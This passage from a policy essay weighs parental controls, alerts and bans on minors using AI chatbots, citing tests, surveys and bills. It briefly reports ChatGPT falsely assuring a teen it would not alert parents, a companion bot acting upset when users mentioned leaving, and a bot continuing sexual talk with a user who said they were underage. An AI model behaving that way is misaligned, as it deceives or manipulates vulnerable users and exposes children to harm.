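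### How children get round age checks

Internet Matters, a British online safety organisation, surveyed 1,270 children aged 9 to 16 and their parents. Euronews (2026) reports that 46% of the children thought age checks easy to bypass and 17% thought them difficult. One mother caught her 12-year-old son drawing on a moustache with an eyebrow pencil for a facial age check, which estimated his age as 15. *Are children safer online?*, by Internet Matters, reports that 32% of children had bypassed a check.

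That figure covers very different methods, so it doesn't directly measure how well the technology works. According to the UK government, the most common were entering a false birth date (13% of children) and borrowing someone else's account (9%). In its *Response to Internet Matters report*, the AVP Association, the trade body for age-verification companies, argues that the numbers are less alarming than they appear. The association has an interest in that conclusion, but it is right about false birth dates, because a site that only asks for a birth date isn't verifying age. Borrowed accounts are a harder problem, since most age checks establish who opened an account, not who is using it.

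Ofcom found that circumvention of age checks appeared low, but warned that children may not admit to it. The services it studied completed over 69 million age checks in the second half of 2025, 23 times as many as in the previous six months. The checks stop some children and redirect others to services without checks. Almost half of the pornography services that children visited had no age checks, and some sites without checks gained users as sites with checks lost traffic.

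Public debate has focused on virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location and so can make a British child appear to be abroad. In July 2026 the UK government decided not to put an age limit on them. Children use VPNs mostly for privacy. Charities and companies had warned that limits could push children towards riskier VPNs and most affect vulnerable groups, such as LGBT+ young people and those living with domestic abuse.

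Ofcom does not expect any age check to work perfectly. *Ofcom names four age checks for UK under-16 ban* (2026) reports that Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, compared the social media ban to alcohol laws, which have not ended underage drinking. The comparison is partly fair, since most people would not abolish the drinking age because some 16-year-olds get hold of cider. But underage drinkers get the same drink as adults, while a 16-year-old who passes as an adult on a chatbot may lose safeguards that the company built for people her age.

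A quarter of the parents Internet Matters surveyed had allowed their child to bypass an age check.

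## Parents' authority and adolescents' privacy

A parent who helps a child past an age check has decided that the child is ready for something the rule forbids. Some of these parents are right, because they know their children better than a legislature does, but a blanket ban gives them no say. Townhall reports that the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, made this complaint in May 2026 about a bill to keep minors off chatbots. The bill had no parental consent option, so parents could not choose when or how their child learned to use the technology.

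Leaving everything to parents has problems too. Hardly anyone would object to a mother reading what her seven-year-old types to a chatbot, but many people would object if she still did so when he was 17. Between those ages, much depends on what she wants to do. "Parental controls" usually let a parent consent to an account, limit hours or features, and see what the child writes or receive alerts about it. A parent can have one of these powers without the others. Bridget's parents could stop her using a companion app after midnight without seeing what she tells it. Reading her conversations would reveal her question on contraception but wouldn't stop her using the app late at night.

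### How the current tools work

A teenager's ChatGPT account is linked to a parent's only if one of them invites the other and the other accepts. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* says that the parent can then switch off features such as voice or image generation and set quiet hours when the teenager cannot use ChatGPT. Parents cannot read conversations. OpenAI may alert them if trained reviewers find a serious self-harm concern or signs of disordered eating, or if it permanently closes the teenager's account over violence. The alert gives the type of concern but none of the teenager's words. Teenagers cannot change the settings, but they can unlink the accounts at any time, and OpenAI then tells the parent.

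A 13-year-old can refuse supervision as easily as a 17-year-old. Parental consent is an even weaker safeguard. OpenAI requires under-18s to have a parent's permission, but Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens*, a product test from autumn 2026, notes that nobody checks for it at sign-up.

Parents who supervise a teenager's account can see which topics the teenager raised with Meta AI over the past week, according to Meta's *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI* (2026). They can tell whether a chat was about fitness or mental health, but they cannot read it. Meta lists the topic even if the chatbot declined to answer. Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026) describes additional alerts about suicide and self-harm. Software flags a conversation, a person reviews it, and Meta tells the parent even if the teenager's meaning is unclear.

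Google lets a child under 13 use Gemini with a supervised account only after a parent turns it on, and does not offer this in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. It advises parents to teach children that Gemini is not a person to confide in. Leaving supervision has greater consequences than on ChatGPT, because Google notifies the parent and temporarily locks the child's supervised devices.

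Google also seems to be preparing alerts for parents. Schenck (2026), in *Gemini prepares to let parents know when kids discuss self-harm*, describes unreleased text in Google's Android app that tells the child a parent will hear about chats "related to hurting yourself". Schenck wonders whether the warning will stop teenagers from mentioning their troubles. That is a real risk, but without the warning, an alert would betray a teenager who thought the conversation was private.

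### Whether the alerts arrive

Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT's parental alerts with more than a dozen new teenage accounts, each linked to a parent's account. Testers played four teenagers in crisis, in conversations lasting from under five minutes to an hour. All four explicitly disclosed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating, but no parent account received an alert.

In its longer tests, the group used one account before OpenAI launched its version for teenagers in August 2026 and another afterward. It sent 990 prompts from the first account over several weeks and received two alerts, one three hours after the first serious disclosure and the other three days after. It sent 450 prompts from the second and also received two alerts, both within an hour of testing such disclosures. One alert can reasonably cover many messages, so headlines about two alerts in 450 prompts make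 the result sound worse than it was. The lack of alerts on the new accounts is more worrying, because a teenager's first disclosure may be the one that matters.

According to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026), OpenAI replied that linking accounts can take several hours while it checks that the adult is the parent, and that it has committed to sending alerts within an hour after that. These delays may explain some of the failures, but Common Sense Media found that some of its accounts had been linked for more than three hours.

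ChatGPT also assured a supposed 16-year-old on one linked account that it would not contact parents, although alerts were on. That misleads a teenager about their privacy, while the parent has a false sense of security.

### What lawmakers would require

Two Senate bills would go further than COPPA's consent rule and California's self-harm alerts, in different directions.

The *CHATBOT Act* (2026), which Ted Cruz, Brian Schatz and two colleagues introduced in April, focuses on parental consent and parents' access to conversations. Children under 13 would need a family account. Teenagers would need verifiable parental consent, which a parent could later withdraw, and companies would have to close existing teenage accounts that lacked consent. Parents of any 13- to 17-year-old could also choose a family account, which would come with "a full record of the conversations" and tools for analysing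 them.

The *CHAT Act 2.0* (2026), which Jon Husted and Andy Kim introduced in July, covers companion and educational chatbots. Husted's first version, in 2025, required parental consent (Office of Sen. Husted's *Husted leads bill to protect children from AI companion chatbots, sexual content* (2025)). The new one requires only a parent's contact details, which the minor may supply, and the text does not require the company to check them. Parents would get controls to "monitor and limit" use, and the company would have to notify them if a minor expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm.

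In the Kim–Husted bill, "monitor" could mean seeing a weekly total of hours or reading every word. The bill also lets minors delete their conversation history, so a parent with full access may find that the conversations are gone. It excludes "productivity, research, or analytical" chatbots, and a company could argue that its general-purpose assistant is one of these. The duty to notify parents has no threshold of severity, no lower level of disclosure for older teenagers and no exception for a child who is afraid of the parent.

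### Why parents should have a say

Parents usually know things about a child that no company does, such as whether she has been eating poorly since March or always exaggerates when she is tired. They also have to find a therapist and sit up at night, whereas a company can close the account. It is hard to hold parents responsible for a child's safety while withholding the information they most need to protect her. OpenAI reasoned in *Introducing parental controls* (2025) that a false alarm to parents was better than staying silent.

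*Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots* (2026) cites research in which 64% of parents did not know that their teenager had used generative AI. The parents in the 2026 study wanted chatbots to take account of their own wishes and their child's needs, which a single national age limit cannot do.

A parent who can set a cut-off and expect a warning in an emergency may also have enough trust to allow a chatbot that she would otherwise forbid. This is a good argument for limits and for alerts about serious danger, but neither requires her to read the conversations.

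### How parents find things out

In a 2000 study of 703 Swedish 14-year-olds and their parents, the psychologists Håkan Stattin and Margaret Kerr found that parents learned most from what their children chose to tell them. Parents learned less by asking questions or by setting rules that made children report their plans. Earlier research had found that teenagers got into less trouble when their parents knew where they were and whom they were with, which seemed to favour surveillance. Stattin and Kerr noted that those studies had mostly measured what parents knew, not how they had found out.

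Later work supports this. *The Swedish longitudinal Gothenland Millennium Cohort for studying wellbeing*, an overview of a long-running study, reports that adolescents' disclosure is the strongest predictor of what parents know and goes with better mental health and less risky behaviour. Rules helped prevent crime, but questioning had no similar benefit and could make things worse for adventurous teenagers and those who got on badly with their parents. However, *Parent-Adolescent Communication and Adolescent Delinquency* followed changes within families and found that when parents asked more, adolescents told them more, and vice versa.

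The Swedish research suggests that teenagers who talk to their parents do better, though some may talk freely because they have little to hide. It doesn't show that surveillance fails to inform parents, because the parents in the research had no way to read a private conversation, and a parent with a full chatbot transcript would certainly learn a lot. But if reading transcripts makes a teenager talk to their parent less, the parent gains information and loses conversations that are more useful.

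*Is parental monitoring just a way to acquire knowledge?* reasonably argues that researchers came to assume, without support from theory or evidence, that monitoring helps only by informing parents. A boy may behave better just because he expects his mother to find out if he doesn't. The same expectation could discourage him from reckless role-play with a chatbot, but also from asking it an honest question about sex.

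Studies of parental-control apps give some reason for caution. In 2018 a team led by Arup Kumar Ghosh analysed 736 reviews by children and teenagers of 37 such apps. Three-quarters of the reviews gave one star, and many reviewers complained that the apps invaded their privacy and damaged relations with their parents. People who write reviews are often annoyed, so this is not a typical sample. In a survey of 215 parents and their teenagers, the same team found that controlling parents were the most likely to use monitoring apps and that more control was associated with more online risk. The apps may not have caused the risk, since parents often install them after something has gone wrong.

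### Why adolescents need some privacy

*Social Media Use and Monitoring for Adolescents With Depression* notes that keeping some secrets from parents is an ordinary part of growing up. Privacy also matters for seeking help, because some teenagers will avoid a conversation they expect to reach their parents, and the parents will then know no more than before. Lord Fraser reasoned similarly in *Gillick*. Nobody has measured how many teenagers chatbot alerts deter. The number would depend on how often false alarms occur and whether teenagers know in advance what triggers an alert.

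The argument for adolescents' privacy is strongest when a parent is the problem. In Common Sense Media's test, one of the teenagers that testers played was Amara, a 14-year-old whose mother had died and who lived with an abusive father. A tester playing one of these teenagers wrote that the father would kill them if ChatGPT contacted him. Common Sense Media treats the missing alerts as a failure of the product, but an alert to Amara's father could have put her in more danger, and she needed it to go to a different adult.

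For a teenager exploring sexuality, a parent's power to read conversations is the most dangerous of the three. Under the Cruz–Schatz bill, a hostile father with a family account could search his son's conversations for signs that he was gay. Meta's weekly topics reveal much less, and a ChatGPT alert would not disclose a teenager's sexuality. But an alert about self-harm leads a parent to ask why, and a boy who hurts himself because he fears his parents' reaction to his sexuality may have no safe answer.

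### Two adolescents mention self-harm

Suppose Mina, 14, and Daniel, 17, each tell a general-purpose chatbot that school has become unbearable and that they have been hurting themselves. Neither mentions wanting to die, and neither has told anyone else. The chatbot should respond with care and direct both to help. Whether the company should alert their parents depends on which principle it follows.

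| Principle | Mina, 14 | Daniel, 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Parents are responsible for their child | Alert them | Alert them, since he is still a minor |
| Prevent serious harm | Alert them, unless home is unsafe | The same |
| Respect competence | Probably alert them, after telling her | Ask him first, and respect a considered refusal |
| Protect confidentiality so that young people seek help | Urge her to tell someone, but send no alert unless she is in serious danger | The same |

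If either adolescent described a plan to die that night, the principles would largely support breaking confidence, as doctors and counsellors do to save a life. The chatbot's provider would still have to decide whom to contact, because a parent may be out of reach or dangerous. In 2025 OpenAI was working out when to call the emergency services if it could not reach a parent, and Meta is building a way to call the emergency services directly.

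The principles conflict over what Mina and Daniel wrote. For Mina, the case for an alert is stronger. A 14-year-old may not recognise how serious self-harm can become, and she depends on her parents to get treatment. The company should tell her before it sends the alert, so she can speak to her parents first or explain why another adult would be safer.

Daniel has a better claim to decide. In England he could consent to treatment himself, and a doctor would normally keep what he said confidential. Older adolescents die by suicide more often than younger ones, so the concern is no smaller at his age, but he should have more control over who finds out. OpenAI's Trusted Contact tool lets adults choose one person to be warned if ChatGPT identifies a serious concern about suicide, but Daniel, at 17, cannot use it. Opening it to him would let him name an aunt or a teacher instead of his parents,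 and OpenAI could still alert his parents if he named nobody and the danger became grave.

The Kim–Husted bill, if it covered the assistant, would require the same notice to both families. It would also bar companion chatbots from providing crisis counselling or calming a crisis, so the chatbot would have to refer each adolescent elsewhere while the company told their parents.

### When nobody is supervising

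Parental controls depend on a parent who accepts the invitation to use them and reads the alerts, and many parents don't. Torney and Radesky, in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, write that parental controls do not help most families, because people don't understand them or don't adopt them. Meta reports that the number of American teenagers under supervision more than doubled in a year, but doesn't give the number. Some parents are ill, work nights or can't read the language of the settings page. Some children live in care, where it may be unclear which adult can give consent.

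Parental consent, limits and alerts fail these children in different ways. If a law requires consent, a teenager with no willing parent loses the account. The Jed Foundation's survey found that unsupported young people are especially likely to turn to AI for their mental health. If limits and alerts depend on a parent, nobody sets the limits or receives the alerts. ChatGPT also lets a teenager link to only one parent at a time, which is a problem for separated families because the linked parent may not be the one at home that night.

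Basic protections therefore have to work without a parent. OpenAI accepts this in principle, writing in *Advancing youth safety and opportunity through global leadership* that responsibility should not fall mainly on parents or young people. To limit hours of use, a company could set a night-time cut-off that is on by default and that a parent may adjust. Alerts to parents are harder to replace, since a company cannot simply choose another adult to receive them. A teenager could name one, or a local authority could provide a contact for children in its care. Without such a contact, the teenager depends on how well the chatbot responds and on whether a helpline answers.

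## The case for excluding all minors, premise by premise

When a chatbot fails a teenager in trouble, there may be no parent or helpline to catch the mistake. A government could decide that the safest course is to keep everyone under 18 away from chatbots. The full argument for doing so has five premises.

1. Chatbots expose minors to serious harm.
2. Minors cannot protect themselves from it.
3. No measure milder than a ban would protect them well enough.
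4. A ban would reduce the harm.
5. What minors would lose is worth less than the harm they would avoid.

Supporters don't have to prove any of these claims beyond doubt, because governments often act on probable dangers. But the argument needs all five, so modest doubts about each add up. If each claim were 80% likely and independent of the others, the chance that all five were true would be about one in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). A minister might still act on those odds if the harm were grave and the loss from a ban small. Each claim could also be true of companion chatbots but false of chatbots in general.

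### Bans so far

Character.AI, an app where people chat with more than 10 million user-created characters, carried out the best-known exclusion of minors. In October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s, and it cut their daily chatting time over the following weeks before stopping it altogether on 25 November. Under-18s could keep their accounts and make stories and videos with the characters, but chatting was the main reason to use the app. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people on Character.AI, points out that a minor can easily sign up with a false age.

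Other companies never officially admitted minors. Anthropic launched its assistant Claude for adults only, and most of the companions in the crisis audit were also officially for adults.

Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025 with four co-sponsors, three of them Democrats. Since the bill left committee in April 2026, Congress has focused on other bills. In June, the House approved a broader set of child-safety measures (PYMNTS, *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects*, 2026). A Senate committee then advanced four bills of its own, some of them about chatbots, and several senators called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. If the GUARD Act does not pass both chambers before this Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors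 will have to reintroduce it.

Australia's rules on companion chatbots restrict categories of content, as Olunrewaju explains, and do not bar minors from the services. Under industry codes that took effect in March 2026, companion services that can produce sexual material or content encouraging self-harm must keep it from under-18s, which in practice means checking ages. The European Parliament's non-binding resolution on a minimum age of 16 is closer to a consent rule than a ban, since parents could admit children from 13, although *Legislation on young people's social media use requires evidence-based decisions* (2026), a medical journal's editorial, describes it as a call for bans.

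### How serious the harm is

Supporters can make a strong case from the number of users alone. About 21 million Americans are aged 13 to 17, and if 64% of them use chatbots, more than 13 million teenagers do. Even if chatbots seriously harmed only one in 100,000 of these users each year, that would be about 130 teenagers a year. The lawsuits and the crisis audit make a figure like that believable.

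The same reasoning would justify banning swimming pools, which kill children every year. To justify a ban, the risk to each user has to be high compared with the benefits and with whatever teenagers would do instead, and nobody has measured that risk. Supporters can reply that the lack of evidence is not reassuring when the product is new and the companies hold most of the data. That is a good reason to make companies share their data, but not to assume that help with algebra is dangerous, since researchers have linked poor mental health to emotional uses of AI and generally not to learning.

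The claim is much stronger for companion chatbots, which did far worse than general assistants in the crisis audit. Users' own accounts also support it. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) collected 895,600 posts from 260 Reddit communities and searched them for signs of attachment and overuse. They used a language model to pick out posts probably written by 13- to 17-year-olds, then sorted quotations from 3,930 posts into themes. One user described using a companion almost every day while giving up sleep, schoolwork and contact with people. Another had a panic attack on waking to find the site down. A character on one app acted upset whenever the user mentioned going away, and another chatbot kept using sexual language after the user said they were underage.

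These accounts show how badly things can go, but not how often. The ages are guesses, and the search terms favoured posts about dependence and distress.

Teenagers seem less worried. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to UK Government announcing a ban on social media*, the Oxford researcher Madeline Reinecke reports that adolescents in her team's research thought AI companionship and romance were unlikely to cause problems, but accepted that they could do harm. She called Britain's minimum age of 18 for romantic chatbots reasonable but narrow. Both the teenagers and the campaigners may be right, because a harm can be rare among teenagers in general but common among those who spend every night with a companion.

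### Whether minors can protect themselves

*Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026) interviewed people who use AI companions. One participant supported age limits because adults can notice when a chatbot becomes inappropriate and steer away, whereas children "don't know what they are looking at". Most children in Common Sense Media's survey overestimated AI's ability to tell true from false, which gives this view some support.

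The description fits a nine-year-old better than a 17-year-old, who reasons about as well as an adult when calm. It also overstates adults' resistance, since adults became surer of themselves after one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot. Supporters of a ban need only claim that minors protect themselves noticeably worse than adults do. For general assistants, that claim is plausible for 12-year-olds but doubtful for 17-year-olds, so a ban that lasts until 18 needs another reason for its final years.

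Companion chatbots raise a harder problem, because understanding the product seems to offer little protection. Namvarpour and colleagues found that users who knew their companion was artificial could still feel guilt, grief and distress. One user knew the chatbot was not real but still felt guilty about pursuing someone at school, because doing so seemed to hurt the chatbot.

This helps the case for a ban, since it suggests that disclaimers and lessons about AI won't be enough. But if knowledge gives so little protection, an adult's greater knowledge won't help much either. Supporters can appeal to an adult's right to take risks, but that right does not show that Owen is less able to look after himself at 17 than he will be at 18.

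### Whether milder measures would be enough

Two Chinese video apps, Douyin and Kwai, offer a restricted "youth mode". *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* (2026) examined more than 8,500 videos collected with the mode on and found no harmful ones. It also surveyed 683 pupils and found that only 41.5% of those aged 12 and 13 and 30.6% of those aged 16 and 17 used the mode, so a highly effective safeguard protected only a minority.

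Parents may not know what needs switching on. *What Parents Can See* (2026) compares Reddit posts about AI by parents and by teenagers. Parents mentioned general assistants about as often as teenagers, in 22% and 20% of posts, but mentioned companion apps only about half as often as teenagers did. Only 62 of the parents' posts named any platform, so the evidence is thin, but it suggests that parents are least aware of companion apps, the products that worry lawmakers most.

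Both findings count against optional safeguards, but a company with some idea of a user's age can also make a teenage version mandatory for teenagers. Other safeguards don't depend on age. A company can train its chatbot to respond competently to anyone in a crisis, and the general assistants in the audit already gave clinically appropriate replies in 83% of conversations. Someone who wants to ban assistants has to argue that the remaining 17% justifies taking them away instead of improving them.

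Ideally, researchers would compare milder limits with complete removal among similar teenagers. The British government's *Social media intervention research 2026* comes close. Participants aged 13 to 17 tried a 15-minute daily limit, a curfew from 9pm to 7am, or deleting their social media apps. But the study was small, relied on participants' own accounts, was not designed to establish cause and effect, and covered social media rather than conversational AI.

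Character.AI's decision to end open-ended chat for teenagers is the best evidence that milder measures fail for companion chatbots, because the company had already given them a more restricted version of the app. If the firm that knew the product best could not make it suitable for minors, a regulator might not manage it either. However, Character.AI was also facing lawsuits from bereaved families. It may have withdrawn because teenage users brought in little money and a lot of legal risk, even if a safer product was possible.

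The choice between a ban and a milder rule may also matter less here than it seems, because an app that sells simulated romance has little left to offer once a law forbids its characters to profess love.

Supporters of a ban also have a political argument that milder rules might work in principle, but the industry will weaken them before they become law. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that technology companies have tried to write state safety rules that exempt some of their key products. Ambrose's case against bans comes from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank partly funded by technology companies.

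That funding does not make the objections wrong. Ambrose fairly points out that all cigarettes contain the same dangerous chemicals, whereas chatbots vary widely. The report also supports duties to respond to suicidal children and rules on disclosing paid content. But it opposes compulsory age checks for all users, content restrictions, legal time limits and rules against sycophancy, and it relies heavily on parental controls and self-regulation. The argument that milder rules are enough is more convincing when it comes from opponents of a ban who support a fair number of those rules.

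Lobbying can weaken a ban as well as a safety duty, because a company that can win an exemption from the duty can also try to have its product left out of the legal definition of a companion. Companies that sell age checks would gain from a ban, so there are commercial interests on both sides.

### Whether a ban would reduce the harm

The closest large test is Australia's rule against social media accounts for under-16s. According to *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia*, an announcement by eSafety, the country's online safety regulator, platforms shut off 4.7 million accounts in the first half of December 2025, when the rule took effect. The number of children kept off social media may be smaller, because one child may have several accounts and some can open new ones.

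eSafety's *Early days, early insights* compares surveys of families from shortly before the law took effect with surveys three months later.

| Children aged 10–15 and their parents | Before | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Children with an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Children who used a restricted platform, with or without an account | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Children who used social media at least daily | About 61% | About 58% |
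| Children who felt that going without social media meant missing out | 43.3% | 36.3% |
| Parents unaware of their child's use, among children who used social media | About one in four | About one in three |

The evaluation follows more than 4,000 children, but EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts* (2026) reports that the later figure for accounts comes from 803 of them. Children's sport, time with friends and signs of problematic use, such as going without sleep, hardly changed, while messaging and gaming increased. The decline in parents' awareness is worrying because a child who has to hide an account may also hide what happens on it, though some parents may have assumed that the law had worked.

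Most of the failure seems to lie with the companies. Social Media Today reports that among children who still had accounts, 50.2% said the platform had not asked them to confirm their age, 37.1% had an account listing them as 16 or over, and 18.2% said the platform had misjudged their age. Few had used a VPN. The regulator, eSafety, noted in its March compliance report, *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), that some platforms let children repeat the same age check until they passed.

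An independent team, Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026), used a different method in *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act*. They surveyed 408 adolescents before and after the law took effect and compared those just under 16 with those just over. The two groups should be much alike, except that the law restricts only the younger one. If the law worked, daily social media use should be clearly lower among those just under 16.

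They estimated a gap of five percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 92 points lower to 83 points higher, which is compatible with almost any effect. Only 87 adolescents were close enough to the cutoff to be included in the comparison. The team had planned its sample to detect a gap of 45 points, far more than anyone could reasonably expect from a three-month-old law.

The simpler before-and-after figures suggest a modest effect. Daily use fell from 78% to 69% among 14- and 15-year-olds and rose from 80% to 89% among those aged 16 and over. More than 85% of the under-16s were still using restricted platforms, mostly through their own accounts. In an editorial summarised by BMJ Group, Amrit Kaur Purba warns readers to separate the effectiveness of the policy from how well platforms carried it out. The distinction matters, but a government considering a ban has to predict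 what companies will do, and Australia's experience is evidence of how they respond.

The findings about age checks probably apply to chatbots too, since a company that does not ask a user's age cannot exclude minors. The findings about behaviour are harder to apply. Teenagers stay on social media largely because their friends are there, so it is hard to leave and pointless to switch to an obscure alternative. A companion app works without friends on it, so a teenager might give one up more easily, but could also replace it in minutes.

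There are signs that this happened when Character.AI withdrew. *AI chatbots and child safety* (2026), a briefing by the law firm CMS, reports that smaller developers set up services for the displaced teenagers and advertised them on social media. CMS considers these services generally far less safe but gives no figures for how many teenagers moved to them.

British age checks on pornography may be a better comparison, because people use pornography alone and can choose among many sites, as with companion apps. Barnes and colleagues cite research in which access to pornography sites fell by 30% to 50% after the checks began. But some of that fall came from adults who refused to prove their age and visitors who moved to sites without checks.

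More of the Australian adolescents also said they had spent less time with AI companions since the law began (23% to 40%, depending on age) than said they had spent more (8% to 12%). This suggests that a social media ban does not drive teenagers to companions in large numbers. But the law had not restricted the 16-year-olds in the sample, and all of these figures depend on the adolescents' memory.

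Suppose that after a chatbot ban, a share *c* of teenage users carry on, using services *m* times as harmful as before because they pose as adults or move to apps without safeguards. Total harm falls only if *c* × *m* is less than 1. If half carry on, the ban reduces harm only if those services are less than twice as harmful. If 95% carry on, as roughly happened with Australian children's use of social media (81.5 ÷ 85.9), services only about 5% more harmful would cancel the gain.

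The calculation assumes that those who quit were at average risk. The teenagers most attached to a companion are probably the least likely to quit under a ban, so counting those who quit would overstate its effect. BMJ Group's *Adolescent social media restrictions may reduce some harms while shifting others* reports a similar concern from Purba and colleagues, who think the results of restrictions depend on how governments implement and enforce them.

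A ban on all chatbots would probably leave *c* high, because search engines, phones and school software now include them. A ban on companions alone has a better chance of lowering it, because these are separate products with their own names and payment systems. A regulator can ask app stores to remove those that ignore the law, though it would have to keep finding new ones.

### What minors would lose

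Defenders of a complete ban can point out that teenagers managed without chatbots until late 2022. In the Turkish mathematics trial, even the better-designed tutor did not raise exam scores. Defenders can also say that teenagers would still have teachers, books and clinics, and that a ban would get them working things out for themselves again.

This answer works fairly well for homework but less well for questions a teenager won't ask a person, because some teenagers who would have asked a chatbot first will ask nobody instead. It also doesn't account for teenagers like Ruth, the 15-year-old who dictates essays because typing tires her, for whom chatbots do something that textbooks cannot. For general assistants, the claim that minors would lose less than they gained is therefore the hardest of the five to defend.

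The arguments for and against excluding minors are more evenly balanced for companion apps. In posts collected by Namvarpour and colleagues, one user wrote that an app had helped them manage their mental health but that, as a minor, they could no longer use it. Another objected that many teenagers use such apps for comfort, creativity and getting through hard moments, not mainly for sexual content. A further post recommended sensible limits for younger users and a block on sexual material instead of removing them completely. Age checks also deterred one user, who left a platform that asked for a face scan because they feared hackers would get their personal information.

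Other users described what they had gained. One tried out different pronouns with a chatbot before using them with anyone else. Another practised romantic conversations and then found the courage to tell a crush how they felt.

Supporters of a ban can reply that people who depend on a product will regret losing it whether or not it was doing them any good. This makes the posts about coping hard to interpret. The reply applies less easily to the user who spoke to a crush, because the companion led to a conversation with a real person.

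Counting posts won't settle the matter, because the study's themes overlap, so one post can describe both comfort and dependence, and because the researchers looked for problems. But the people in these posts had all already built a companion into their lives, and arguments about bans often leave out how much less a 12-year-old who has never had one loses by waiting.

This is a reason to treat existing users differently from new ones. Namvarpour and colleagues recommend technical and emotional support for leaving, and control over what the chatbot remembers. Character.AI took a modest step in that direction by reducing its time limits over a few weeks. The GUARD Act would instead freeze existing accounts.

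### Arguments that do not depend on incapacity

A government could base its decision on whether companies have shown that their AI systems are safe for minors, rather than on what teenagers are capable of. 5Rights' *Children are not test subjects* presents a joint statement, endorsed by 13 UN agencies and international organisations, that AI systems must never interact with children unless companies have rigorously tested them for safety and designed them to respect children's rights. Health Professionals for Safer Screens' *Reclaiming Childhood in the Digital Age* makes a similar case about social media, noting that companies generally have to show that toys, medicines and vehicles are safe before selling them widely.

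Nobody knows how often AI companions harm teenagers. On this argument, that gap supports a ban, because companies should have found out before they started selling.

It is difficult to decide what counts as proof of safety. A car can pass its crash tests and still kill people, and a medicine can be approved despite its side effects. No test can cover everything a chatbot might write, so requiring proof that no harm is possible would exclude every chatbot permanently. A 2025 California bill, AB 1064, came close to this standard. It would have kept minors from using any companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm or causing certain other harms. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because it could have led to a total ban.

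A regulator could choose a standard that a good product can meet. It could test each new model on simulated crises like those in the audit and have clinicians grade the answers. Companies could then run supervised trials with consenting 16- and 17-year-olds before admitting younger users, much as drug companies usually test medicines on adults first.

Under such a scheme, minors could use any product that passed. The burden-of-proof argument therefore supports keeping them off untested chatbots, but not off all chatbots regardless of their record. It is strongest against companion chatbots, most of which would have failed a reasonable crisis test at the time of the audit.

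Peer pressure is a different reason for a ban. A girl may wish that nobody in her class used an app and still join because everyone else has. A rule for the whole class can then give her what she wants, while abstaining alone would only isolate her. Early results from Australia's social media ban fit this account. Fewer children felt they would miss out without social media, and parents felt less pressure to allow what other parents allowed, although most children were still using it.

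The argument applies poorly to companion chatbots, because a conversation with a character is private and few American teenagers use Character.AI. It applies better to homework. If half the class hands in essays that a chatbot wrote, a pupil who does the work alone may get lower marks for more effort. But schools can solve much of that problem with supervised writing and exams, without stopping anyone from using an assistant in the evening.

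The last argument is that a simple rule is easier to enforce. A regulator can check a ban by having a 15-year-old volunteer try to open an account, whereas checking a design rule means deciding whether thousands of private conversations were too flattering.

The rule is simple about age, but companies will dispute which products it covers. Even a plain age limit can be slow to enforce, as Australia has found. To win a penalty, eSafety has to prove in court that a platform failed to take reasonable steps, which means examining what the platform could have done, how well it would have worked and what it would have cost. In October, ten months after the law took effect, *Australia prepares to sue social platforms over age violations* (Hutchinson, 2026) relayed a report that the government planned to sue Meta, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube. In November the country's highest court began hearing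 challenges to the law, according to *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* (ABC News, 2026).

A legislature could avoid the dispute over reasonable steps by making companies liable for every minor they serve, whatever precautions they took. Violations would be much easier to prove, but companies would have a strong reason to demand identity documents from every adult and to turn away any customer whose age they doubted.

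## Graduated access as an alternative to a ban

Under graduated access, a young person gains access to a service in steps until she can do everything an adult can. A company that doubts a customer's age can give her a restricted version instead of turning her away. Supporters hope this will remove most of the danger of chatbots while keeping most of their usefulness.

### Steps by age, feature, default and readiness

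A step by age gives everyone new access at the same birthday, which is simple and predictable but, like any age limit, ignores differences in maturity among people of the same age. A step by feature withholds one function and leaves the rest, so a 13-year-old can use an algebra tutor while simulated romance remains unavailable even at 17. A step by default starts with a safeguard switched on. Its effect depends largely on who may switch it off, because a time limit that only a parent can change is mandatory for the teenager.

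Young people could gain more access as they show they are ready for it, for example by passing a test or using a limited version for some months without trouble. This approach treats them as individuals, but a formal test of maturity would be intrusive and easy to coach for. Britain plans a lighter form for social media, in which 16- and 17-year-olds will judge their own readiness and change the settings when they choose.

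### What happened to young drivers

Graduated driver licensing has existed long enough for researchers to measure its effect on crashes. New Zealand introduced it in 1987, Florida became the first US state to adopt it in 1996, and every state now has some version. Learners first drive only with a licensed adult in the car, usually for at least six months. In the intermediate stage, teenagers may drive alone, but not late at night and, in most states, not with several friends in the car. They usually get a full licence at 17 or 18. Teenagers must pass tests to move up, so progress depends on readiness as well as age. The scheme restricts driving in the conditions where new drivers crash most, but still lets teenagers drive to school.

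A 2011 Cochrane review found that the crash rate among 16-year-olds typically dropped by about 15% in the first year of graduated driver licensing. The rate counts crashes per head of population, so it can fall because 16-year-olds drive less or because they drive better. Pinar Karaca-Mandic and Greg Ridgeway tried to separate these effects in 2010 and attributed the drop to less driving.

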